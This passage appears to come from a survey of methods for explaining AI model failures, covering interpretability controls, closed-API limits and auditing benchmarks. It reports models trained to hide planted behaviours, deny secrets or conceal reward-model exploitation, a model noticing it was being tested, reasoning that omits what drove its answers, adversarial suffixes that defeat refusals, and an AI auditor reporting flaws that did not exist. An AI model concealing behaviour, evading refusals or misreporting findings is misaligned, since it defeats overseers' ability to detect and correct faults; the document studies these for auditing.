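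Groups from a second experiment did better. Its questions take two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question, which asks who the film's main character is, into the two-step question. Across three models, this made the answer begin with the intermediate name, such as "Simba", in 26 of 32 cases. Using random neurons instead never changed which of the two answers was more likely. The groups also worked on rephrased questions but had much weaker effects on unrelated ones, as expected if they are specific to their subject.

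Even here, part of the effect came simply from disrupting the model. Copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85% to 92% of the right answer's lead. When Yavuz set a separately chosen group to zero, Qwen3-1.7B changed its answer about the country of the *Mona Lisa*'s painter from "Italy" to "France", which is neither the right country nor the painter's name.

An investigator should run the altered model on the failing prompt, on similar prompts that the original model handles well, and on ordinary text. If suppressing a feature stops Gemma's accusation against Senator Blackburn but also leaves the model unable to name the state she represents, the feature probably carries general knowledge about her.

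### Random neurons, shuffled evidence and untrained networks

A comparison with random neurons or directions is necessary but easy to pass, because most neurons contribute little to any one answer. The capital-city group passed it easily. Using values from other prompts of the same kind is a stricter control.

Labels need a control too, since a reader can find some connection between a transcript and almost any list of features. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had a small language model write audit reports on 60 policy passages, using each passage and evidence from inside another model, such as SAE labels and logit lens readings. When the internal evidence came from the wrong passage, the reports cited almost as many pieces of evidence as when it came from the right one. Of the 60 reports, 39 were largely right about the passage but badly misused the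 internal evidence, and only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. A stronger model might have detected the mismatch, but people could make the same mistake.

An investigator can run a similar test by placing the real feature list among lists from other failures, then asking a colleague to pick the list that belongs to the transcript. If the colleague can't, the labels add little to the explanation.

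One control is to apply the same method to an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They measured how well a language model could use an automated description of each feature to tell which tokens activated it. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones.

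A random network still gives the same word a similar vector each time, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to a word such as "senator", and that feature is easy to describe correctly. When the researchers gave every token a fresh random embedding each time it appeared, the descriptions' scores fell to about chance. Features from the random networks also responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. A feature that responds to accusations in any wording is therefore better evidence that the network learned something than one that responds to the word "accused".

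Other work has found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite a study of one-layer language models in which the scores separated the two, and one of chess models in which SAEs extracted much more structure from the trained ones. They also found a larger gap in small models in their own experiments. The problem seems to be worst for larger language models, which are the ones people mostly want to explain.

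Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained but fixed parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. One of the baselines is only partly random, because it lets each feature's direction move until its cosine similarity with the random starting direction is 0.8. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, such a direction can have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, which is high in a space with thousands of dimensions. Even so, a high interpretability score is weak evidence that the model uses a feature, and suppressing the feature during the failure being explained is a better test.

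### Agreement between methods

If two methods give the same explanation, it is less likely to come from a quirk of either. How often they agree depends on choices that seldom appear in a summary. Mahale (2026) tested this in *Explanation Multiplicity* by having GPT-2 Small complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to score connections, what to put in place of removed ones, and how to measure success. Every option came from a published implementation.

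Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale turned each circuit into a standard statement about which layers were responsible and how many components were involved. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1%, was that a widely spread mechanism in the early layers was responsible. The next, at 28.5%, was that a small mechanism in the late layers was responsible.

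Some of this disagreement came only from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only the layers of same-size circuits, 27% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits. Circuit discovery therefore finds more than chance would produce, but one analyst's result from one set of options is weak evidence. The study covers one old model and one task, so the figures may be quite different for other models and tasks.

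Agreement between methods is also stronger evidence when the methods can fail separately. Two verbalizers may invent the same plausible detail. Measuring a neuron's direct contribution to the wrong word's logit and patching that neuron rely on different calculations, so agreement between those results is stronger evidence than agreement between two verbalizers.

### Examples chosen because they worked

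The theory of superposition gained much of its early support from one example. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as the network storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons, and that this was the only such circuit he and Olah ever showed.

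An investigator who tests many features can find a convincing one by luck. If they try 1,000 features on one failure and keep any whose effect is larger than 99% of random effects, about ten will pass even if none of them explains the failure. They should therefore report how many features they tried, and on how many other failures the same approach found nothing.

Fixing the choices in advance also helps. Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome. Yavuz used one wording of each question to choose the neurons and kept the other wordings for testing. When a failure has occurred only once, an investigator has no second transcript to hold back, but can write paraphrases of the prompt first, choose the features using the original prompt, and then test them on the paraphrases.

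### Several explanations for one behaviour

More than one explanation of the same behaviour can pass all of these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possibility. The networks computed simple logical functions such as XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It might compute "A or B" and "A and B", then answer 1 if only the first is true. Or it might compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then answer 1 if either is true.

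| A, B | "A or B", "A and B" | "A but not B", "B but not A" | XOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The final column is the same either way, but the intermediate steps differ, so these are incompatible accounts of what the network does.

In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for ways to place each one in the network so that swapping activations had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such placements, including some for each algorithm.

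Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once lowered the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are much larger but also compute many more functions, so we can't use these counts to determine how many explanations a language model's behaviour has.

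In at least some cases, a model contains more than one circuit for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that completes the Mary-and-John sentences, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. However, each ran with all other connections set to zero, which never happens in normal use. As with the dormant pathways in patching, this shows what parts of the model can do, but not which of them produced a given answer.

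Yavuz's results on two-step questions support the same conclusion. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group of neurons changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only slightly preferred the right answer and in 4 of the other 13, because many different changes can reverse a slight preference.

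Researchers disagree about whether different circuits implement different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using input tokens that were more or less common in the training data. The circuits looked different but were largely interchangeable. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Mahale's circuits, by contrast, were hardly alike in what they did, probably because Mahale varied the method, whereas Makou and colleagues varied the inputs and kept the method fixed.

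Whether it matters that several explanations fit depends on their purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that it could be reasonable to accept them all if each predicts the model's behaviour and helps to control it. A developer who finds two groups of neurons that each stop a failure has two possible repairs. But someone who monitors only one of two routes to a failure may miss it when it occurs through the other. Mahale has in mind companies using circuits under the EU's AI Act to account for how their systems make decisions. If a company filed such an account, a second analyst could file the opposite one.

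The practical way to choose between two competing explanations is to look for a prompt or an intervention for which they predict different outputs. If nobody can find one, choosing between them won't affect any decision about the model.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers can also test the methods on cases where the answer is already known. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) includes a model built with a known circuit. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), five methods for finding circuits scored between 0.71 and 0.81 on this model, compared with 0.44 for choosing connections at random. The methods are useful, but they still make many mistakes.

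The correct circuit isn't known for ordinary models, so MIB measures how closely circuits of various sizes reproduce the full model's preference for the right answer. A score of 0 is perfect. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best score was 0.00 on arithmetic, 0.09 on simple multiple-choice questions and 0.18 on hard school science questions, against about 0.74 for random circuits. On the smaller models, some of the best results came from averaging several methods and from dropping connections whose effect changed sign between samples of prompts. This gives some support for checking whether results agree across methods and prompt samples.

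SAEs have done worse on tests like these. SAE features were no better than the ordinary entries of the vector on MIB's task of isolating a single concept. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four SAE designs reconstructed the activations fairly well but found only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth found 43%. A rare failure may well depend on a rare feature, which these results suggest an SAE could miss.

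MIB also includes a task only if the model gets at least 75% of it right, so it tests explanations of what models do well. The nearest equivalent for testing explanations of failures is a model organism, which is a model that someone has deliberately given a fault.

### How often an alarm is right

Some explanations rest on a detector, as when someone reports that a "falsehood" probe fired on the output. Suppose the probe catches 90% of failures and gives a false alarm on 10% of good outputs. If 1% of outputs fail, then 100 of every 10,000 do. The probe catches 90 of them, but it also fires on 990 of the 9,900 good ones. The share of alarms that are right is

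$$\frac{90}{90 + 990} \approx 8\%.$$

On a test set where half of the outputs are failures, 90% of the same probe's alarms would be correct. Researchers often use balanced test sets like this, which can make a probe look far more reliable than it will be in use. For a failure as rare as the Qwen upload (one in 100,000), only about one alarm in 11,000 would be correct.

A lower false-alarm rate helps most. For half of the probe's alarms to be right when 1% of outputs fail, its false-alarm rate would need to be about 0.9%. A second detector with the same error rates as the original probe, applied only to the outputs that the probe flags, would leave 81 real failures and 99 false alarms out of 10,000 outputs, so 45% of its alarms would be right. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if they were trained on the same examples.

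A probe's false-alarm rate matters even when the investigator already knows which output was bad. If the probe fires on a tenth of good outputs, its firing on the bad one doesn't explain much.

### Full understanding or practical use

How strict these tests should be depends partly on the purpose of interpretability, which researchers have never fully agreed on. The original goal was to reverse-engineer a model completely, as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one purpose was to anticipate problems nobody had seen yet, including in models that did not yet exist.

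Cammarata thinks this goal is closer than most people believe. An improved image model is the first non-trivial network Cammarata claims to mostly understand, and AI agents could now run experiments on neurons and circuits at a much larger scale. testingthewaters finds Goodfire's work interesting and well thought out, but notes that outsiders don't know whether its techniques apply to leading companies' models, whose architectures are secret.

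Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up full reverse-engineering as its main aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends using tasks that stand in for the larger problem and can be tested on current models. By this standard, an SAE isn't worth using if it finds the cause of a failure no faster than a simple probe or a few well-chosen prompts, even if its features are elegant.

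Anthropic's team has made a similar move towards research that Lindsey expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer faults. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that more incidents need investigating, and investigators often want to know what the model was "thinking" or what in its context led it to act.

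The pragmatic standard seems right for judging an explanation of a particular failure. An explanation that predicts when the failure will recur and leads to a working repair is useful even if most of the model is still not understood. The weakness of this standard is that researchers can only score a method on failures they already know about. Those tend to be common failures or ones the researchers planted, and a method that does well on them may still miss a fault that nobody has thought to look for.

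## What can be learned through a closed model's API

An outsider cannot probe, patch or diff ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. To explain one of their failures, an outsider must work from the text the API returns and whatever else the provider sends with it. Providers now send less than they did in early 2025.

### What the APIs return at the end of 2026

The table draws mainly on OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and *Changelog* (2026), and on Anthropic's *Thinking* and *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The entry on fine-tuning Claude comes from the software company Tessl (2026).

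| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written reasoning | A summary, on request | A summary, hidden by default on newer models |
| Token probabilities | None from GPT-6 Astra, or from other GPT-6 models while they reason | Not offered |
| Temperature | Fixed in the same cases | Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject custom values |
| Forced opening words | Not offered | Newer models reject them |
| Fine-tuning | Existing customers only, until 6 January 2027 | Through Amazon's cloud service |
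| Fixed versions | Yes, alongside names that move to new versions | Yes |

Google's documentation describes more access in some places. In March 2026 Google Cloud listed token probabilities and a seed among the settings for Gemini on its business platform, Vertex AI. A seed fixes the random draws, so the same request should produce the same words, apart from rounding differences. But a listed setting may not work on every model. Google's guide to model settings, *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*, warns that the latest general-use Gemini models no longer support a custom temperature. A user complains in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that one of Google's newer APIs leaves out the token probabilities.

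These probabilities show which other words the model might have written, but not what made them likely. When Google introduced them, its *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* overstated what they reveal by saying that "the model's reasoning is no longer a black box."

Claude's API used to offer some of the missing features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return summaries instead, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Developers could also write the first words of Claude's reply, which Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* advertised as unique to Claude. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support this. Without it, nobody outside Anthropic can replay a rare Claude failure from partway through, the way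 Cohere and Check Point did with Qwen.

The APIs for the newest models also restrict edits to a recorded conversation. If an agent reads a web page, reasons about it and then deletes the wrong file, an obvious test is to change one sentence on the page and rerun everything after it. With GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI drops any reasoning that came after the edited text. The API for Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if the edited conversation still includes that later reasoning. The investigator can resend the conversation without the reasoning, but then both the sentence and the reasoning have changed. OpenAI describes its rule as a safeguard against distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's outputs. That is a reasonable commercial concern, but the rule also hinders investigations of failures.

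### What token probabilities once revealed

In 2024, token probabilities from some closed models could be used to work out $d$, the number of entries in the model's final vector. The unembedding matrix has $d$ columns, and every full set of logits is a weighted sum of those columns, even though the set may contain 100,000 numbers. Anyone who can recover enough full sets can therefore find $d$ by counting how many are linearly independent.

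In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) spent under $20 to recover the unembedding matrices of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, through the API, up to an unknown linear transformation. They also found that the models' final vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 entries, respectively. They told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the method harder to use.

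This method recovered, at most, the last matrix. It could not recover the earlier layers, where a model retrieves a fact or fails to, so it would have done little to explain a false answer.

### Updates and retirements

A provider can change the system behind a model's name, while a downloaded file of weights stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed a bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images, and kept the same names. If GPT-6 Sol misread a chart on 23 September, anyone who reruns that chart now is testing the repaired system. OpenAI also uses the name "chat-latest" for the model currently in ChatGPT, and switched it to a new version at least four times between June and November.

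OpenAI announced those changes. After a silent update, an investigator may not know that the system has changed. Suppose a user reports that a prompt produces an insult 1% of the time, and 300 reruns are all clean. With fixed weights, a 1% rate would give that result only about 5% of the time, so the report would look doubtful. With an API, the provider might have replaced the weights, edited the hidden instructions or added a filter the day before the reruns, so the investigator can't tell whether the failure was fixed or never happened.

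Anthropic promises that, from the Claude 4.6 generation onwards, it will not change the weights or configuration behind a model name. This helps a lot, but users have to trust Anthropic, because proving which version answered a request is an unsolved problem, according to Dehghantanha and Homayoun.

Outputs may also change while the weights stay fixed. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the text as AI-generated. Such watermarks usually influence which tokens the software samples.

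Providers eventually retire closed models. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT's seahorse replies, on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, along with fine-tuned copies of both. After GPT-4o shuts down, outsiders will be unable to repeat Betley and colleagues' emergent misalignment experiment on the original model unless OpenAI gives them special access. Anyone who sees a failure in a closed model should save the exact request, the reply, the time and the model name, and start rerunning the request the same day.

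### Checking whether repeated answers agree

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a way to detect invented answers by asking the same question repeatedly. A simple version needs only text:

1. Ask the question several times, with some randomness in the sampling.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Another language model compares them, and two answers belong together if each implies the other. "Born in Paris" implies "born in France", but not the reverse, so those two would be in separate groups.
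3. Work out the share $p_i$ of answers in each group and compute the entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$.

Suppose someone asks ten times where a little-known novelist was born. Six answers mean Paris, three mean Lyon and one means Brussels, so

$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 \text{ nats}.$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten with different meanings would score 2.30. Grouping by meaning matters because a model can answer "Paris" in ten different sentences. If each wording counted separately, those sentences would also score 2.30, even though they all give the same answer.

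Averaged over the question sets and models tested, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 79% of the time, compared with about 69% for entropy that ignores meaning. The main version weights groups of answers with the same meaning by their token probabilities. Counting the answers in each group worked about as well, and this can be done through the many APIs that no longer return probabilities.

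The score measures disagreement, so it misses any falsehood that a model repeats consistently. If ChatGPT answers ten times out of ten that a seahorse emoji exists, the entropy is 0, the same as when it correctly names the capital of France every time. The score would also miss most false answers that training has deliberately reinforced. Ten samples can also miss real uncertainty, because a model that gives its main answer 90% of the time has a 35% chance of giving it ten times in a row.

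When a question has one right answer, high entropy is a fairly good sign that the model is guessing, but it doesn't show whether the model never learned the fact or failed to recall it. High entropy can also mean that the question has several right answers, as when the model is asked to name any French novelist.

### Finding the words that matter

Researchers can also measure some of the prompt's influence through the API. A closed model may give different replies to the same prompt, so comparing one reply before a change with one reply after it proves very little. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, therefore compare sets of replies. They replace one word in the prompt with several others of similar meaning, one at a time, and sample many replies to each version. Software turns each reply into a vector that represents its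 meaning, and the distance between two vectors measures how much the two replies differ in meaning.

With $y$ for replies to the original prompt and $y'$ for replies to the altered one, the effect of the change is

$$E = 2\,\overline{d(y, y')} - \overline{d(y, y)} - \overline{d(y', y')},$$

where each bar is an average over pairs of replies. The last two terms subtract the variation that occurs without any change to the prompt.

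Suppose a model is asked for legal advice, and every reply recommends either going to court or settling. The distance between two replies is 0 if they agree and 1 if they don't. With the original name in the prompt, 90% of replies recommend court. With another name, 50% do. The average distance is 0.5 between the two sets, 0.18 within the first and 0.5 within the second, so $E = 2 \times 0.5 - 0.18 - 0.5 = 0.32$. If the name made no difference, $E$ would be about 0. Rauba and colleagues use a similar example, in which a person's name influences legal advice when it should be irrelevant.

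Testing a 30-word prompt with five replacements per word and 20 replies per replacement takes about 3,000 requests. That is affordable, but testing an agent's 50,000-word transcript the same way is not. Because the method changes one word at a time, it can miss two words that each produce the failure alone, just as ablating one attention head can miss a backup head. It also doesn't work for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs, because 20 replies will almost never include one.

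### Asking the model why

The easiest methods are to read the model's reasoning or to ask the model afterwards why it gave an answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested the first in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in only 39%.

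A model's later explanations of its answers can be wrong in the same way. When Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it found one group of features that estimated the sum and another that computed its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The explanation is a plausible continuation of the conversation, and nothing in ordinary training requires it to match the computation that produced the answer.

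METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that such results are less discouraging than they look. A model can follow a simple hint without mentioning it, but when METR used hints that required several steps of work, the written reasoning nearly always showed the model using them. Written reasoning is therefore a better guide to a long calculation than to a bias that can act within a single pass through the layers. It may be becoming a less reliable guide to long calculations too, since newer models can do more without writing out their steps.

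All of this evidence comes from raw reasoning. In late 2026, customers see a summary instead, and in Claude's case a different model writes it. If the summary doesn't mention a hint, either the model that did the reasoning or the one that summarized it could have left it out. According to Anthropic, several recent Claude models may also refuse if asked to write out their internal reasoning in the reply.

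Stated reasons are still useful as hypotheses. If a model writes that it rejected a loan application because of the applicant's income, an investigator can raise only the income and see whether the decision changes. The Qwen upload shows why this check is necessary, since the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools and then immediately used one.

### Studying an open model instead

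Researchers can also find a similar failure in an open-weight model, explain it there, and assume the closed model works the same way. How well this works seems to depend on what the two models share. The odd rows in gpt-oss were a useful guide to GPT-5 because the two models have the same vocabulary. Gemma and Gemini, both from Google, also share a tendency to write distressed replies.

Training one model on another's outputs can also make the two alike. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used open models to find strings of odd characters that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. The strings worked on up to 87% of requests to GPT-3.5, but only about 2% of requests to Claude 2. The researchers suggest this difference may be because one of the open models, Vicuna, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT.

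Similar behaviour is weaker evidence of a similar mechanism. Of the features that worked best in Vetter and colleagues' four misaligned open models, only Gemma 3's closely resembled GPT-4o's. Several models lose track of repeated words, but the way Llama-2 recognises the first token appears to be unique to it.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun give low confidence to conclusions about a closed model drawn from an open stand-in, and note that nobody has a good way to calculate how uncertain those conclusions are. It is sensible to use the open model to make a prediction that would otherwise be surprising, then test it on the closed model. For example, if a pair of tokens chosen by studying an open model, such as Yona and colleagues' "Sch Com", disrupted a closed model as a repeated word does, that would be good evidence that the two models share a mechanism.

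### Relying on the developer, or on arranged access

Developers can inspect their own closed models, and they sometimes publish what they find. OpenAI's persona features and Anthropic's natural language autoencoders both came from such work. They can also search their training records, as Anthropic did for Claude's Russian replies and OpenAI did for the goblins.

The drawback is that the developer chooses which failures to investigate and which results to publish. Tencent, for example, published no analysis of the model behind Yuanbao's insults.

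Some developers have given outside evaluators more access than ordinary customers get. For its evaluation of GPT-5 in summer 2025, METR received the full reasoning for some of the model's outputs, along with background information from OpenAI. The reasoning showed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and occasionally guessed that METR was the tester. The final answers alone would have given no direct evidence of this. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models through their APIs, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed.

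Neither arrangement gave the evaluators weights or activations. METR could read that GPT-5 suspected it was being tested, but could not suppress whatever represented that suspicion to see whether the model then behaved differently. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that developers could allow such experiments without handing over the weights, for example by letting auditors work on the company's premises or run approved tools remotely. Investigating a single failure might require even less access. An outside investigator could send the developer the transcript, control transcripts and a written prediction, and ask it to run one patching experiment and publish the result whether or not it matched the prediction.

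## Measured comparisons of open-weight inspection and API access

To measure how much internal access helps, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask investigators to find it with different tools. The broadest of these experiments, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026), gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or flattering every user. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it.

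They also trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. In the milder version, the model imitates answers with the confession edited out. The stricter version also penalises the original confessions. That makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under study, and in most setups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. With 16 runs per model, each overall success rate is based on 896 runs.

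| Added to chat | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Forced openings, model-written user messages or raw completion, used singly | 34.5–35.0% |
| Forced openings in batches | 51.6% |
| Model-written user messages in batches | 53.2% |
| Raw completion in batches | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In raw completion, the model continues plain text without the usual chat markers. To get a model-written user message, the agent stops the conversation where the user would speak and lets the model write that turn. In the batch versions, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and the agent sees all the results together.

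The five white-box tools were the logit lens, an SAE, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations and given the same concealment training, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models given the stricter concealment training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Across all 56 models, the average success rate barely changed.

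### Tools that show the answer and agents that miss it

Extra information made the agent worse, even though it could still chat. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and their transcripts suggest several reasons for it.

The agent never tried raw completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Other tools misled it. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent used its limited tokens investigating them.

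The agent also failed to form the right hypothesis from good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expect. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, a strong hint, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and didn't check for this kind of cheating.

White-box tools could help a lot when the agent did follow the evidence. The agent uncovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the SAE, and 14 with activation oracles. But batches of forced openings or raw completions did at least as well, each uncovering the bias in 15 runs.

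AuditBench probably understates how much these tools can help someone explain a bad output. The SAE, the logit lens and the oracles always showed readings from the same 50 generic prompts, so the agent couldn't apply them to a suspicious reply. An investigator with a transcript of the failure would read the activations from that transcript.

### Black-box tools that need open weights

Sheshadri and colleagues classify forced openings, model-written user messages and raw completion as black-box tools, because they only involve putting tokens in and taking tokens out. But many customers of closed models can't force openings, and customers can't use the other two tools when the service inserts the chat markers itself.

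The 35.5% in the table is therefore the closest figure for an ordinary API customer. Someone who has downloaded the weights can reach 58.0% without reading any activations, which may be the most practical advantage of open weights in the experiment.

But it's unclear how much of the gap comes from control over the tokens. Without batching, the same tools were no better than chat, so batching matters too, and an API customer could also send ordinary chat messages in batches. AuditBench has no exact test of batched chat. The closest is Petri, a program that holds many automated conversations with the model and summarises the most worrying ones. Agents given its summaries succeeded in only 30.9% of runs, but Petri's standard scenarios mostly test for sabotage and similar high-stakes misbehaviour, which few of these models had.

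### Extracting secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) ran a narrower comparison in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models that use a piece of information but deny having it. One kind of model gives hints about a secret word, another follows an instruction written in Base64, a simple text encoding, and a third answers as though it knows the user's gender. A smaller model then tried to guess the secret from a single exchange, with the help of one technique.

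When the prompt asked for the secret directly, the best techniques were forcing the model's reply to begin with words such as "My secret is:" and having the model write the user's part. These succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. The logit lens and SAEs also helped in those two settings, but less. For the secret word, techniques worked well only in combination, for example when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

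Cywiński and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the weaker white-box results. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the activations during the refusal may not contain it. On ordinary questions, which the model needed the secret to answer, white-box readings improved the guesses in most settings. The same readings from the original model, which had not been trained for secrecy, gave little or no help. Someone looking for hidden information should therefore read the activations when the model is using that information, as well as when it is asked about it directly.

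In an earlier draft of the study, white-box methods looked much better on the secret word, but this advantage depended on how the researchers had planted the word. The training data for it contained no unrelated conversations, and the models' activations became biased towards the word whatever the prompt. When the researchers added ten times as many unrelated examples and repeated the test, the advantage disappeared.

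### Finding a root cause with natural language autoencoders

The best result for internal access comes from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model organism that adds chocolate to recipes. The model's training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the reward models that grade answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of those biases and conceal that it was doing so.

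To succeed, an agent had to show that the model had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon. Listing the odd habits was not enough. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and under 3% of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools.

That is a large relative improvement, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time, and some experimental choices favoured the NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLAs at a layer where earlier research had already located the concept of reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the concept that links them, and someone investigating an unknown fault wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit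 for evidence from the model's internals. This was reasonable because the old rules had undervalued such evidence, but it makes comparison with earlier results harder.

In one setup, agents that could search the pretraining text often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and NLAs added nothing. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse, because they expected the cause to be in that data and mostly looked there.

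### Auditing clinical models by queries alone

For much simpler models, queries can be enough. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to predict a patient's outcome from 25 facts. They made 24 faulty copies of these models. Some underestimate the risk for one group of patients by subtracting 1 from the log-odds, which lowers a predicted risk of 50% to 27%. Others reverse the effect of a known risk factor or add a sudden jump in risk, for instance above a certain age.

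GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times without knowing which ones were faulty. It could only send in invented patients and read the predictions. It found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs, and all three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed risk factor.

It also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted fault. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang set in advance. Most of those described real effects that were too small to pass, but 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model.

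A script written to find the faults found all 24, though the people who wrote it knew which kinds to look for. GPT-6 Astra had some of the same help, because its prompt named the three kinds of fault.

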